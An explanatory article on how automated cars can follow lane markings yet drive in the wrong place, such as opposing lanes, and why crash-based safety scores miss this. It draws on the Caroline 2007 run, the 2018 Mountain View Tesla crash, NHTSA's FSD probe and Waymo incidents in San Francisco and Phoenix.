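# Out-of-context failures of automated driving and why safety scores can miss them

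## What the failure is and what a safety score counts

An automated car steers by what is near it, such as painted lines, the kerb, traffic cones, and the vehicles and people around it. It can handle all of these correctly and still drive in a way that any motorist would recognise as wrong. A clear example is driving in the lane meant for oncoming traffic, as driverless taxis run by the American companies Waymo and Zoox have done on public roads. If that lane is empty, nobody gets hurt and nobody has to brake. Whether the safety scores used by companies and researchers reflect the mistake then depends on what those scores count.

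In one hypothetical case of this kind, an automated car drives in the left-hand lane of a straight two-lane road in the United States, where traffic keeps to the right, on a dry day. Each lane is 3.6 metres wide. A double solid yellow line runs down the middle of the road, and a solid white line marks each outer edge. The car is 1.9 metres wide and stays exactly in the centre of its lane, leaving 85 centimetres between each side and the nearest line. It travels 150 metres in ten seconds at a steady 15 metres per second (54 km/h, or about 34 mph), which is below the speed limit. During that time, no other vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian is on the road or about to enter it, and nothing blocks the right-hand lane.

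In this empty-road example, only the paint looks odd. On US roads, yellow lines separate traffic moving in opposite directions and white lines separate lanes going the same way. *DriveJudge* (2026), which grades driving with an AI model that reads images and text, includes this rule in the model's instructions. The yellow line should be on the car's left, but here it is on the right. A person would probably see that at a glance, but a program that only has to find the two edges of a lane doesn't need the colour.

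### Three tests for an out-of-context failure

"Out-of-context failure" is a descriptive phrase, not a standard term. Driving fits the phrase when it passes three tests:

1. The car satisfies its local cues, meaning the nearby features it steers by, such as a lane line, a cone or the absence of an obstacle.
2. The wider situation makes the action wrong all the same.
3. An ordinary driver looking at the scene would notice.

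The first test is easier to pass than it sounds. ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022) covers driving systems that can behave dangerously even when no part is broken. One of its sample goals is "staying between the lane markings", which the car on the empty road achieves for all 150 metres.

For the second test, the wider situation might be the direction of the lane, a sign the car passed a minute ago, or a fire crew at work up ahead. The same scene can make one action right and another wrong, so Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, judge the scene and the action together. Their catalogue has 112 scenarios, each with one proper response and one improper one. For example, the car should drive past a picture of a stop sign rather than brake for it, but it should stop rather than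 drive on if a charged fire hose lies across the lane.

The third test excludes judgement calls on which sensible drivers would disagree. It's a bit vague, since people sometimes drive the wrong way too. Czarnecki (2026), in *Systematizing the Unusual*, usefully narrows it by using a licensed, alert and unimpaired driver as the reference, which is close to the law's "reasonable person". Czarnecki argues that if such a driver could handle a foreseeable hazard, an automated vehicle should handle it at least as safely.

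The nearest research term is "semantic anomaly", which *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) defines as a strange combination of things that are each familiar on their own. Its examples include Tesla cars whose driver assistance switched itself off because of a truck carrying unlit traffic lights, or which braked for a stop sign pictured on a billboard. The cars had arguably detected these things correctly, since there really were traffic lights on the truck.

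That is narrower than the usual machine-learning idea of an "out-of-distribution" input, which is any input that differs statistically from the training data. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a rainy day for a system trained only on drives in sunshine. On the empty road, the asphalt, paint and good weather are each ordinary, though the view from the wrong lane, with yellow paint on the right, may well be rare in training data.

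Semantic anomalies are not quite the same as out-of-context failures, however. In the billboard and truck cases, an object is out of its usual place, whereas on the empty road every object is where it belongs and the car is out of place. Elhafsi and colleagues also apply "semantic anomaly" to what the machine observes. An out-of-context failure is something the car does, which is closer to what Adejumo and colleagues try to judge.

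A faulty camera might report the centre line a metre to the left of where it is, causing the car to straddle the real line. This case fails the definition's first test, because the car has bad data about its local cues and isn't satisfying them. The standards make a similar distinction. The ISO 26262 series covers faults in electrical and electronic parts, while ISO 21448 covers hazardous behaviour in systems without such faults. Adejumo and colleagues place the failures they study under ISO 21448.

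The case is less clear if a fault in the unit that works out the car's position sends the car into the opposing lane, where it then keeps perfectly between the lines. That driving would pass all three tests whatever an engineer later found in the logs, because the tests depend on how the car drives and not on the cause.

If a double-parked lorry is blocking the car's proper lane, the car might cross the yellow line, go round the lorry slowly with a clear view ahead, and come back. For a few seconds it would be exactly where the empty-road car was, but the manoeuvre fails the second test for an out-of-context failure because the situation calls for going round. The instructions in *DriveJudge* allow for this sort of manoeuvre, on the grounds that a check on driving direction might not make sense when a car takes the wrong lane temporarily. If the car stayed on the left for another 150 metres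 after passing the lorry, the lorry would no longer justify its position, and the driving would be an out-of-context failure again.

If an automated car is waiting at a red light and another driver runs into the back of it, the crash isn't an out-of-context failure, even if people are injured, because stopping at the light was correct.

### The other "out of context" in car-safety standards

"Out of context" has an unrelated meaning in ISO 26262, one of the car industry's standards. *A Semi-Formal Verification Methodology for Efficient Configuration Coverage* (2024), a paper on checking configurable digital designs, describes the standard's "safety element out of context" as a safety-related part that its maker did not develop for any particular system or vehicle.

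ISO 21448, which covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), has a matching idea, and *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) describes the procedure. A supplier often knows only some things about the vehicle its component will go into. So it writes down assumptions about how the carmaker will use the component, develops the component on that basis, and documents the weaknesses it finds. The carmaker then has to establish that the assumptions hold in the whole vehicle.

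The supplier of a lane-detecting camera might assume, for instance, that another part of the car detects the direction of travel in each lane. If no other part does, a component developed "out of context" could contribute to an out-of-context failure. The two terms still differ, because the context in the standards is the vehicle around a component, while the context in the failure is the road and the traffic rules around the car.

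### How an automated car chooses its path

Engineers have traditionally split the job into stages:

- Perception turns the data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects and lane edges.
- A detailed map, together with an estimate of the car's position on it, supplies things the sensors may not pick up, such as the direction of each lane.
- Routing selects the roads that lead to the destination, much as a phone does.
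- Planning picks a path and a speed for the next few seconds.
- Control converts the plan into steering, acceleration and braking.

*When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tests several driving models in simulation. Each model produces a four-second plan, and a separate controller then steers a simulated car along it, so the car's path is not exactly the one the model planned.

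A driving system built in stages usually gets the direction of each lane from a map. If the map is right and the system has correctly identified the car's lane, the planner can rule out the opposing lane or treat it as a last resort. If the position estimate is off by one lane, or roadworks have moved the traffic since the map was made, the planner may treat the opposing lane as the correct one. The car can then drive smoothly down the wrong side of the road even if every later stage works perfectly.

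A simulated car built by Elhafsi and colleagues shows how parts that each work correctly can together produce a bad result. A detector identified stop signs and traffic lights, and simple fixed rules made the car obey them. When the researchers put a stop sign on a billboard, the detector identified it and the rules made the car stop. In tests with billboards and with trucks carrying traffic lights, the car stopped in unsafe places, such as the middle of an intersection or a freeway.

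Some developers replace several of these stages with a single learned model, called "end-to-end". It takes in camera images, sometimes with other sensor data, and directly produces a path or steering commands. Developers train it on large amounts of recorded driving, and it need not contain any written rule about lane direction that someone could inspect. The model may well have learned to keep to the right, but it may also have learned mainly to stay between two lines. In recordings of normal driving, the two habits nearly always produce the same path, so training on those recordings does little to favor one over the other. More generally, Elhafsi and colleagues describe how learned models pick up correlations that hold in a particular dataset but break down outside it.

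It also matters whether anyone is supervising. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the usual scale, which runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). At Level 2, which is driver assistance, the system steers and controls speed, but a human driver must stay fully engaged the whole time. At Levels 3 to 5, the system performs the complete driving task and is called an "automated driving system". NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, uses the same distinction in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. When something goes wrong, a Level 3 system can hand over to a person who has to be ready to drive, while a Level 4 system must cope by itself within the conditions its makers specify, such as one city in fair weather. Level 5 has no such limits.

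With driver assistance on the empty road, the human driver is responsible for noticing the mistake and pulling back to the right. Driver assistance depends on the driver, who may be distracted or asleep, and ISO lists a sleeping driver among the kinds of misuse that designers should foresee. A driverless taxi has no driver, so the system has to notice its own mistakes. In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems, which require them to drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

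### Four kinds of safety score

A safety score is any number or pass mark that people use to say how safely a system drives. The main ones fall into four kinds.

**Proximity measures** use the distances and relative speeds between the car and other road users. The best known is time-to-collision, the gap to another vehicle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 30 metres from a stationary van and approaching it at 15 metres per second has a time-to-collision of two seconds.

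**Benchmark scores** combine several checks on driving in recorded or simulated scenes. *Driving is a Game* (2025) lists the checks in the nuPlan benchmark, which include whether the car stays on the drivable surface, whether its time-to-collision stays above 0.95 seconds, how much progress it makes, and how many metres it drives in oncoming traffic (driving-direction compliance).

The designers of a benchmark also decide how to combine the checks. Some checks go into a weighted average, while others are gates that multiply the whole score, so failing one can reduce it to zero. The driving score of the CARLA simulator, which *LeAD* (2025) uses, is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with each collision, red-light violation or missed stop. A check can also have zero weight, as driving direction did in the original score of the NAVSIM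 benchmark.

A **crash rate** is the number of collisions of a given kind divided by the distance driven. NHTSA makes companies report certain crashes if an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact, but it doesn't make them report how far their vehicles travelled, so calculating a rate from its counts requires mileage from another source. A company with more crashes than its rival may have driven many more miles.

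**Counts of broken rules** record how often a car violates traffic law, whether or not anyone is nearby. *TrafficSignBench* (2026), a set of simulated tests of whether cars obey road signs, treats this separately from the usual driving scores, because a car can break a rule and still reach its destination without a collision.

These kinds overlap in practice. The nuPlan score, for example, includes both a proximity measure and a traffic rule. The kinds differ more clearly in what must be present before they can register anything. A proximity measure needs a second road user or an obstacle, and a crash rate needs an impact. A rule count needs neither, but someone must have chosen the rule and be checking for violations.

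## Cars that follow lane lines into the wrong place, from Caroline to Tesla

A lane follower, which only keeps a car between two painted lines, could drive all 150 metres of the empty-road example. Many ordinary cars have one. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, the safety engineer Koopman describes the common form of driver assistance as lane centring combined with a cruise control that keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead.

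### How a lane follower steers

The program repeats three steps many times a second:

1. It searches the camera image for painted lines and works out where each one lies relative to the car.
2. It fits a smooth curve to each line and plots a path midway between the two.
3. It compares the car's position and heading with that path and turns the wheel to reduce the difference.

The sums are short. If the left line is a distance *l* from the middle of the car and the right line is a distance *r*, then the car sits (*r* − *l*)/2 to the left of the lane's centre. A basic controller steers to the right by an angle of

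*k*₁ × (offset to the left) + *k*₂ × (angle by which the car points left of the path)

and a negative answer means steering left. Engineers choose *k*₁ and *k*₂ so that the car returns to the centre promptly without weaving.

On the empty road, the car is in the middle of the lane for oncoming traffic, 1.8 metres from each line. The offset is zero and the car points straight down the lane, so the wheel stays still. These numbers would be the same in the correct right-hand lane, because the formula has no term for the direction of traffic. If a gust pushes the car 30 centimetres to the left, *l* falls to 1.5 and *r* rises to 2.1, and the controller steers it back to the middle of the wrong lane.

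Other information could reveal the mistake, but each kind has gaps.

| Information | What it would show on the empty road | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Line colour | The yellow line is on the car's right and should be on its left | Britain, Germany and many other countries paint centre lines white |
| Signs | Signs beside the car's lane face the other way | A long stretch may have none, and "wrong way" signs stand mostly at ramps and one-way streets |
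| Parked cars | Any at the left-hand kerb would point towards the car | There may be none, and some places let people park facing either way |
| Map | The stored direction of the lane is opposite to the car's | A sideways position error of more than 1.8 metres can pick out the wrong lane |
| Route and recent path | The car crossed a double yellow line, or finished its last turn on the wrong side | A simple lane follower keeps no record of either |

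Commercial systems are more elaborate than the three steps. In 2018, Tesla's Autosteer used a forward camera, radar and ultrasonic sensors, according to *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), a crash report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). It steered by the lane markings and any vehicle directly in front. It usually kept to the centre of the lane, but could shift sideways to leave room for a truck or a guardrail. If the sensor data were too poor, a message told the driver that Autosteer was temporarily unavailable, but freshly painted lines in an opposing lane would provide excellent data and so would not trigger the message.

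Tesla told drivers that Autosteer was for highways with a centre divider, clear markings and no cross-traffic. A lane follower can ignore direction on such a road because a physical barrier or a strip of land separates it from the opposing lanes. But the software did not enforce the limit. The NTSB found that drivers could switch Autopilot on wherever it could detect lane markings, which includes two-lane roads like the one in the example.

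### Caroline's wrong turn in 2007

A car can have a map of the lanes and still end up in the wrong one. In 2007 DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, held the Urban Challenge, a contest for driverless cars on a former air base in Victorville, California. The Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany entered Caroline, a Volkswagen Passat with radar, laser scanners and four cameras for tracking lane markings. Its digital map combined sensor data with DARPA's description of the road network. Caroline's team was one of 11, out of 89, that reached the final.

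In the first test of the qualifying event, Caroline had to turn through gaps in moving traffic and follow other cars round a circuit. On its first run, it drove into the opposite lane. Rauskolb, Berger and colleagues (2014) explain in *Caroline* that the team reconstructed the run in a simulator. Barriers around the course had narrowed the proper lane. The software classified them as stationary obstacles in the car's way and plotted a path into the opposite lane to overtake them.

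The team's explanation did not involve painted lines, so this was not strictly a lane follower's error. It is closer to the case of the double-parked lorry, where crossing the line is correct because something blocks the road. Caroline's software applied that exception to objects that only edged into the lane. A person would have seen that the barriers ran around the course and that there was nothing to get past.

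The repair was awkward and took several attempts. After the engineers changed several parameters, Caroline drove five good rounds, then turned off at a corner where the surface was a mixture of concrete and tar. The software had detected the difference in colour and steered towards surface that looked similar. With that fixed, the car waited too long to merge, and the judges asked for bolder driving. With the next settings, it drove briskly but failed to give way to oncoming traffic. A more cautious version completed about eight clean rounds.

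About 2.5 kilometres into the final, Caroline came up behind a traffic jam. It apparently treated the last stopped car as another stationary obstacle, tried to go round it, and got stuck on a bank of earth. Tuning had got it past the barriers, but the software still had trouble distinguishing obstacles it should pass from traffic it should wait behind.

Rauskolb and colleagues describe small programs, called validators, that monitored each simulated drive and checked the car's speed, its distance from other objects and whether it had stayed in its lane. These programs could catch a lane departure only if someone had simulated the situation that caused it, and the team seems to have simulated this one only after the real car had failed.

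### The Mountain View crash

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X hit the end of a concrete barrier on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California. The driver, a 38-year-old software engineer on his way to work, died in hospital. Autopilot was running two driver assistance systems, Autosteer and Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, the second of which holds a set speed or follows the vehicle ahead.

The Tesla was in the second lane from the left. The lane to its left split off as an exit, and a paved triangle, which highway engineers call a gore, opened up between the two lanes. The gore was 630 feet (192 metres) long, with a white line down each side and nothing painted inside. A crash cushion stood at its wide end, in front of the barrier.

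| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 to 6 seconds | The Tesla followed another car at 64 to 66 mph, about 83 feet (25 metres) behind it. The driver had set the cruise control to 75 mph |
| 5.9 seconds | About 560 feet (171 metres) from the cushion, Autosteer turned the steering wheel 5.6 degrees left, towards the gore |
| 3.9 seconds | About 375 feet (114 metres) away and inside the gore, the cruise control no longer detected a car ahead and began to accelerate from 61.9 mph |
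| About 3.5 seconds | The software picked up the gore's right-hand line and tracked the lines on both sides |
| 0 seconds | The Tesla hit the cushion at 70.8 mph |

GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash*, a trade-press account of the investigators' findings, reports that the software was tracking both lines. The crash report gives the other timings.

By the end, the car was roughly centred between two real white lines, as a lane follower is supposed to be. If the gore widened evenly, it was about 7 feet across where the Tesla began to accelerate, and it reached the width of an ordinary lane, about 12 feet, some 200 feet before the cushion. The Tesla sped up because, once it left the traffic lane, its cruise control no longer detected the car ahead. The collision warning gave no alert and the automatic brakes did not engage, because Tesla had designed both to recognise vehicles, not crash cushions.

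The reason Autosteer turned left is less certain. NTSB established that the system made the turn and that it detected no hands on the wheel at the time. NTSB also found that the gore's right-hand line, which was the left edge of the Tesla's lane, was worn and faded in its first half. The line on the far side of the gore was easier to see. Tesla's engineers suspected that the software had briefly lost its lane prediction, had locked on to the clearer line further left, or both.

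Where Autosteer began to turn, the gore was perhaps 2 feet (0.6 metres) wide. Under the second explanation, if the software treated the far line as the edge of the lane, *l* would grow from about 1.8 metres to 2.4 while *r* stayed the same. The calculated centre of the lane would move 0.3 metres to the left and keep moving left as the gore widened. This fits the facts, but it remains an inference. Bright sun was also shining towards the camera from slightly left of centre, and the investigators could not determine its effect with certainty. They attributed the steering to limitations in the vision software and said the exact reason was unknown.

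The swerve may not count as an out-of-context failure, because a system that has lost its lane has bad data about its local cues. The last three and a half seconds fit the definition much better. The software was tracking real lines, and any attentive driver could see that the space between them led to a barrier.

A game was running in the foreground on the driver's phone when the car crashed. The logs don't show whether he was holding the phone, but he didn't brake or steer. The NTSB listed the probable cause as Autopilot's steering and the driver's failure to respond, which it attributed to distraction, probably by the game, and overreliance on Autopilot. He might have lived if the crash cushion had worked. A Toyota Prius had crushed the cushion eleven days earlier when it went into the same gore at more than 75 mph, and California's highway department had not yet replaced it.

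### Shortcut learning

Modern lane detectors, like end-to-end models, learn from examples, and this can lead to the same mistake in a different way. A trained model may rely on a cue because it worked during training, even though it only usually indicates the right action. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Caroline's trouble with concrete and tar looks like a small version of it, since a matching colour is normally a decent sign of where the road goes.

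Suppose a developer trains a driving model on a million moments of ordinary driving. In 999,800 of them, "stay between the nearest two lines" and "stay between the lines on the correct side of the road" produce the same steering. A model that has learned only the simpler rule is right 99.98% of the time, and the other 200 moments barely affect its average error. These figures are invented, but the imbalance is realistic because people seldom drive in the opposing lane and developers tend to train on good driving.

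Robert Geirhos and colleagues measured how much image-recognition networks rely on texture as a shortcut in *ImageNet-trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture* (2019). They made pictures in which an object's shape and texture conflicted, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin, and asked people and neural networks to name the object. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people went by shape about 96% of the time, while ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ordinary photographs, did so about 22% of the time. When the researchers trained the same kind of network on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless as a clue, it went by shape about 81% of the time.

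The network had been able to learn shapes all along, but texture had been enough to classify ordinary photographs. By analogy, a developer who wants a car to respect the direction of a lane should include training examples in which the lines look perfect but the lane is wrong, and the correct response is to leave it. The analogy is limited because naming a cat in a still picture is very different from driving. The Mountain View investigators also didn't trace the steering there to a shortcut, and they couldn't say exactly what had gone wrong inside the software.

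After the crash, Tesla changed its lane software, and said the new version predicted lanes better on hilly and curving roads. From June 2018, Autosteer also alerted drivers immediately if their hands were off the wheel and it detected unusual lane lines, or if it found no valid lane and had no vehicle to follow. The NTSB could not say whether these changes would have prevented the crash. That July, California painted chevrons inside the gore. Tesla said the chevrons would not have affected the software in the crashed car, but that later versions might use them to tell a gore from a lane.

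Newer systems have far more information than the positions of two lane lines. Many robotaxis carry detailed maps, and some developers are adding models that can reason about a whole scene. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more capable product than Autopilot, makes turns and responds to traffic lights. With version 12, in 2024, Tesla replaced most of the hand-written code for city streets with a single network trained on video of people driving. That network's input includes the signs, the parked cars and the colour of the lines, but the network may not use them.

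### Full Self-Driving in opposing lanes

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system, and Tesla requires an attentive driver at all times. In October 2025 the US regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into whether FSD breaks traffic law, covering about 2.88 million vehicles. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, 44 from public complaints and 14 from crash reporting and the media. Fourteen involved a crash, and 23 people were injured, none fatally.

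Most of the reports concerned running red lights or entering opposing lanes. The agency counted 18 complaints, two crash reports and two media reports about opposing lanes and wrong-way driving. Some described a Tesla entering the opposing lane during or after a turn. Others described the car crossing a double yellow line while going straight, or trying to turn the wrong way into a road despite the signs. A few complaints alleged more than one kind of violation, so the totals for each kind overlap.

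Only 3 of the 44 complaints involved a crash, so at least 15 of the 18 about opposing lanes or wrong-way driving involved none. A count of collisions would have missed those errors. The regulator learned of them because drivers noticed and reported them, so the 18 complaints don't show how often such errors happen. The complaints are also allegations, and the agency had not confirmed each one.

At Mountain View, Autosteer was keeping the car in a lane but misidentified which lane it was in. In the FSD reports, NHTSA describes the system commanding a lane change into opposing traffic, so the error may lie in choosing a path rather than in finding the lines. The public documents don't establish a cause, but possible ones include a misread marking, a wrong map or a shortcut learned in training. To help distinguish these, NHTSA's follow-up letter, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), requires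 Tesla to state for every alleged crash what the system perceived of the signs and lane boundaries, whether that was accurate, and whether it conflicted with the map.

By 3 December 2025, the date of that letter, the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports across all types of violation. It also asked how many miles Tesla's customers had driven with FSD on.

Tesla had trouble counting its own cases. It searched its records for words that people might use to describe a traffic violation, which brought up a lot of unrelated material. In January 2026 it told NHTSA that it still had to check 8,313 possible matches by hand. If Tesla had a reliable automatic log of every time FSD entered an opposing lane, it presumably would not have needed to search this way.

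NHTSA later gave the company until 13 April 2026 to describe its changes to the software. That month, Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reported that NHTSA and the company had held a series of meetings about the violations. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, an overview published after a crash in mid-October 2026, gives the date the investigation opened but mentions no recall, upgrade or closure.

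NHTSA did move a separate FSD investigation up a stage in March 2026, to an "engineering analysis" of about 3.2 million vehicles. That investigation is about whether FSD copes with glare, dust and other causes of poor visibility, not about opposing lanes. NHTSA based the upgrade on nine crashes, one of them fatal.

Tesla's robotaxis have made the same kind of mistake. The company launched its service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with about a dozen Model Y cars, each with a human observer in the front seat (Techdirt, *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis Failing To Adhere To Basic Austin Traffic*, 2025). A passenger's video from the first days shows one of them leave a left-turn lane without turning, cross a double yellow line and drive along a lane meant for oncoming traffic, without hitting anything. The cause is unclear from the video, because a late change of route, a map error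 and a misread lane could all look alike from the passenger's seat. Zoox has also recalled robotaxi software over cars crossing the centre line.

### What a supervising driver can catch

Drivers using driver assistance are supposed to notice and correct errors like these. The driver at Mountain View had done so at least twice. On 27 February and again on 19 March 2018, Autosteer steered his car to the left, and he steered it back within two seconds. His hands were on the wheel both times. The car's log had no location data, but NTSB concluded from his daily routine that both incidents appeared to have been near the same gore. On 19 March he texted a friend that Autopilot had almost led him into the median again.

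Four days later he had nearly six seconds to react and did nothing. He knew the car made this error and had corrected it on the same commute when he was paying attention to the road, but he missed it when he wasn't. One driver can't prove a general rule, but his case is strong evidence that warning people about a fault isn't enough.

Koopman gives reasons to expect this. People are poor at monitoring something that nearly always works, and they get worse as it improves. If a car stops at half of all stop signs, its driver will stay ready to brake, but hardly anyone will be ready when a car that has stopped at 999 in a row runs the thousandth. An alert person expecting trouble may respond in a fraction of a second, while someone who has tuned out can take tens of seconds to work out what is going on. A driver whose car has kept to the correct side of the road for months learns not to check.

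Even an alert driver may have too little time to prevent the error. Suppose a car is in the centre of its proper lane, with 85 centimetres between its side and the yellow line. If the system starts to move it sideways at one metre per second, it reaches the line in 0.85 seconds. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond will be 65 centimetres into the opposing lane. Some reports to NHTSA suggested that FSD had changed into an opposing lane with little warning or chance for the driver to intervene. The agency's investigation focuses on whether such sudden moves defeat the supervision that the system depends on.

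On the empty road, the difficulty is the opposite: the driver has ten seconds to act but little warning. The car moves smoothly, no one sounds a horn, and only the view through the windscreen shows that something is wrong. A driver who is watching the road and thinking about it should catch the error easily, but one who glances up from a phone may see two lines and a clear road, and look down again.

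Driver monitoring helps only partly. In 2018 Autosteer judged attention by small forces on the steering wheel. In the conditions before the Mountain View crash, it would wait three minutes after last detecting the driver's hands before showing a first alert. The NTSB called this way of measuring attention ineffective. Since 2024 Tesla has relied mainly on a camera that tracks the driver's face and eyes. This is a real improvement, but Digital Trends notes that, according to Tesla's manual, the camera doesn't work in poor light or if sunglasses hide the eyes. In October 2026 a Tesla drove past cones and flares through a closed stretch of freeway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not confirmed this.

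Koopman divides the responsibility between drivers and manufacturers. He expects drivers to cover for obvious and predictable limits, such as a system that is not designed to detect traffic lights. If a failure is so sudden or surprising that an ordinary person could not be expected to counter it, he regards it as a design defect, whatever the manual tells drivers to do. By that standard, the manufacturer is responsible for an abrupt swerve across a double yellow line. Responsibility for a long, uneventful drive down the wrong side of an empty road is harder to assign. An attentive driver would stop it, but Koopman argues that good automation makes drivers less likely to pay attention.

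## Waymo and Zoox robotaxis in the opposing lane

In April 2024, a driverless taxi from Waymo, part of Google's parent company Alphabet, travelled on the wrong side of a street in San Francisco. Nobody was at the wheel to correct it, and a unicyclist apparently tried to do so by riding in front of it. The taxi hit nothing, so Waymo had no crash to report to the regulator. The drive became public because people nearby filmed it.

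### San Francisco, April 2024

The Waymo incident happened at about 9:30 on a Friday evening, with a passenger in the car, according to The Washington Times (2024). In the most detailed account, the San Francisco Chronicle's *Wrong-Way Waymo Avoided San Francisco Crash, Company Says* (2024), the Waymo was heading west towards the junction of Mission and Second streets, behind a crowd of people on electric scooters and unicycles. It crossed a double solid yellow line and drove in the nearest eastbound lane for nearly two blocks, braking on and off. Four oncoming vehicles passed it in the far eastbound lane, so it did not meet them head-on. A German report, heise's *Robotaxi in oncoming traffic*, says the car was in the wrong lane for at least 30 seconds. Accounts differ on whether a unicyclist got the car to return to its own side or only made it stop after it had returned.

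Waymo told the Chronicle that the car had detected a risk that someone in the crowd had fallen over, and that it started to pass when the opposing lane was clear. Waymo said the car then stayed on the wrong side "for longer than necessary" to avoid getting too close to the riders or cutting them off. According to heise, the video casts doubt on whether the lane was clear, because it shows several vehicles coming towards the car. The Chronicle's description mostly resolves this objection, since the lane the Waymo moved into could have been clear while the lane beside it was not.

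The length of the manoeuvre is harder to explain, but it might have grown because the crowd was moving. Rough arithmetic with invented speeds illustrates this. A car moving at 7 metres per second takes about three seconds to cover the 20 metres or so needed to get past a person lying in the road. If a crowd of riders is spread over 30 metres of road and moving in the same direction at 5 metres per second, the car gains only 2 metres on it each second. Getting from 10 metres behind the last rider to 10 metres ahead of the first then takes 25 seconds, and the car travels 175 metres in that time.

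The car could also have stopped when it was level with the middle of that imaginary crowd. Five seconds later, the last rider would have been 10 metres ahead, and the car could have pulled in behind. Waymo's statement doesn't explain why the software failed to do something like this, or make clear whether anyone had really fallen.

The first few seconds resemble the case of the double-parked lorry, because crossing the line was reasonable if a fallen rider was blocking the lane. The rest of the drive fits the definition of an out-of-context failure fairly well. The car was in a marked lane with room ahead and gave the riders plenty of space, but it stayed on the wrong side of the road long after a careful driver would have given up on the pass. Jalopnik's *Waymo Robotaxi Drives Into Oncoming Lane To Avoid Unicyclists* reports that in one video a rider calls out, "Wrong way, Waymo. Waymo,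 you fool." The incident differs from the empty-road example mainly because so many other people were around.

### Phoenix, June 2024

Two months later, just after 11 a.m. on 19 June, a police officer in Phoenix, Arizona, saw a Waymo driving east in the westbound lanes through roadworks. He turned on his lights, and by his account the car then took off in the intersection. It pulled into a parking lot, where he walked up to the window and found nobody inside. The Independent's *Nobody’s home* reports that he told a support agent, over the car's speaker, that the vehicle had driven into oncoming lanes. The agent promised to look at the video.

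This is in some ways the closest real case to the empty-road example. Waymo called the oncoming lane "unoccupied", and IoT World Today's *Phoenix Police Officer Bemused After Pulling Over Driverless Waymo Taxi* reports that no other vehicle was involved and the taxi had no passengers.

Waymo attributed the error to "inconsistent construction signage", which could mean that the signs contradicted each other or that they contradicted the car's stored map. Contradictory signs might have confused a human driver too, but if the signs conflicted with the map, most people would have followed the signs.

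What happened next is also unclear. Waymo told The Independent that something "blocked" the car from returning to the correct lane for about 30 seconds, but didn't name the obstacle. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Driverless Waymo gets pulled over by police* instead reports the company as saying that the officer blocked the car, which then had to impede oncoming traffic. If that is right, the lane did not stay empty for the whole incident. According to police dispatch records reported in Tangermann's *Police Pull Over Car for Driving on Wrong Side of Road*, the car also ran a red light and "FREAKED OUT". Waymo said the car had moved forward to clear the intersection, which from a patrol car would look much the same as driving away from the police.

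Driving on the wrong side meets the second and third tests of the definition, since the lane was for oncoming traffic and the officer saw the problem at once. The first test depends on which cues the software was using. If it followed a line of cones or a misleading sign into the wrong lane, it satisfied its local cues. If it misread where the lane edges were, it had bad data, which makes the case closer to that of the faulty camera. Running the red light is a separate violation either way.

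The officer didn't issue a ticket. According to Tangermann, the dispatch records give the reason as "UNABLE TO ISSUE CITATION TO COMPUTER". So the drive would not appear in counts of crashes or traffic tickets.

When FOX 10 asked Waymo about possible errors, the company answered that its cars were "three-and-a-half times more likely to avoid crashes" than people. That may be true, but it has little bearing on this incident, because the car hit nothing. In a crash rate, the drive would count very slightly in Waymo's favour because it added a few metres without a collision.

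### The federal investigation

The US regulator, NHTSA, was already investigating Waymo when the Phoenix stop happened. On 13 May 2024 it had opened PE24016, a "preliminary evaluation", the first stage of its process for finding safety defects. The investigation covered Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, used in an estimated 444 vehicles. NHTSA's opening document, *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024; ADS means "automated driving system"), lists 22 incidents, including 17 crashes, and no injuries. The crashes included collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles.

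NHTSA learned of all 17 crashes from reports that companies must file. It learned of the other five incidents from public sources, which is where it found the cases of opposing-lane driving. Without those sources, its investigation would have covered only the crashes.

Ten days later NHTSA sent Waymo a letter, *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024), with a longer list of 31 incidents. Eleven have no crash-report number, so the agency supplied links to posts on YouTube, Reddit, Twitter (now X) or Instagram. Two of the eleven concern opposing lanes. One, with a Reddit link, is the San Francisco drive, which Waymo had told the Chronicle was a "unique event". The other, with a Twitter link, is of a Waymo in an opposing lane "when attempting to enter traffic". This was a different manoeuvre, but it suggests that Waymo's trouble with opposing lanes was not limited to encounters with groups of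 unicyclists.

Another Waymo on the list repeatedly left its lane in Phoenix while following a towed tree. The case resembles that of the truck carrying traffic lights that caused problems for Tesla's driver assistance, since trees, like traffic lights, don't normally move along the road. NHTSA later asked Waymo how its system handles usually stationary objects that are moving, such as those on a trailer.

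For incidents that had not required a crash report, the agency asked for all video from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation until at least 30 seconds after it. It also asked for reconstructions showing the car's planned path and its predictions of what other road users would do, and for a short explanation of the car's decision-making. Such evidence could show whether a car misread the lane or misjudged an overtaking manoeuvre.

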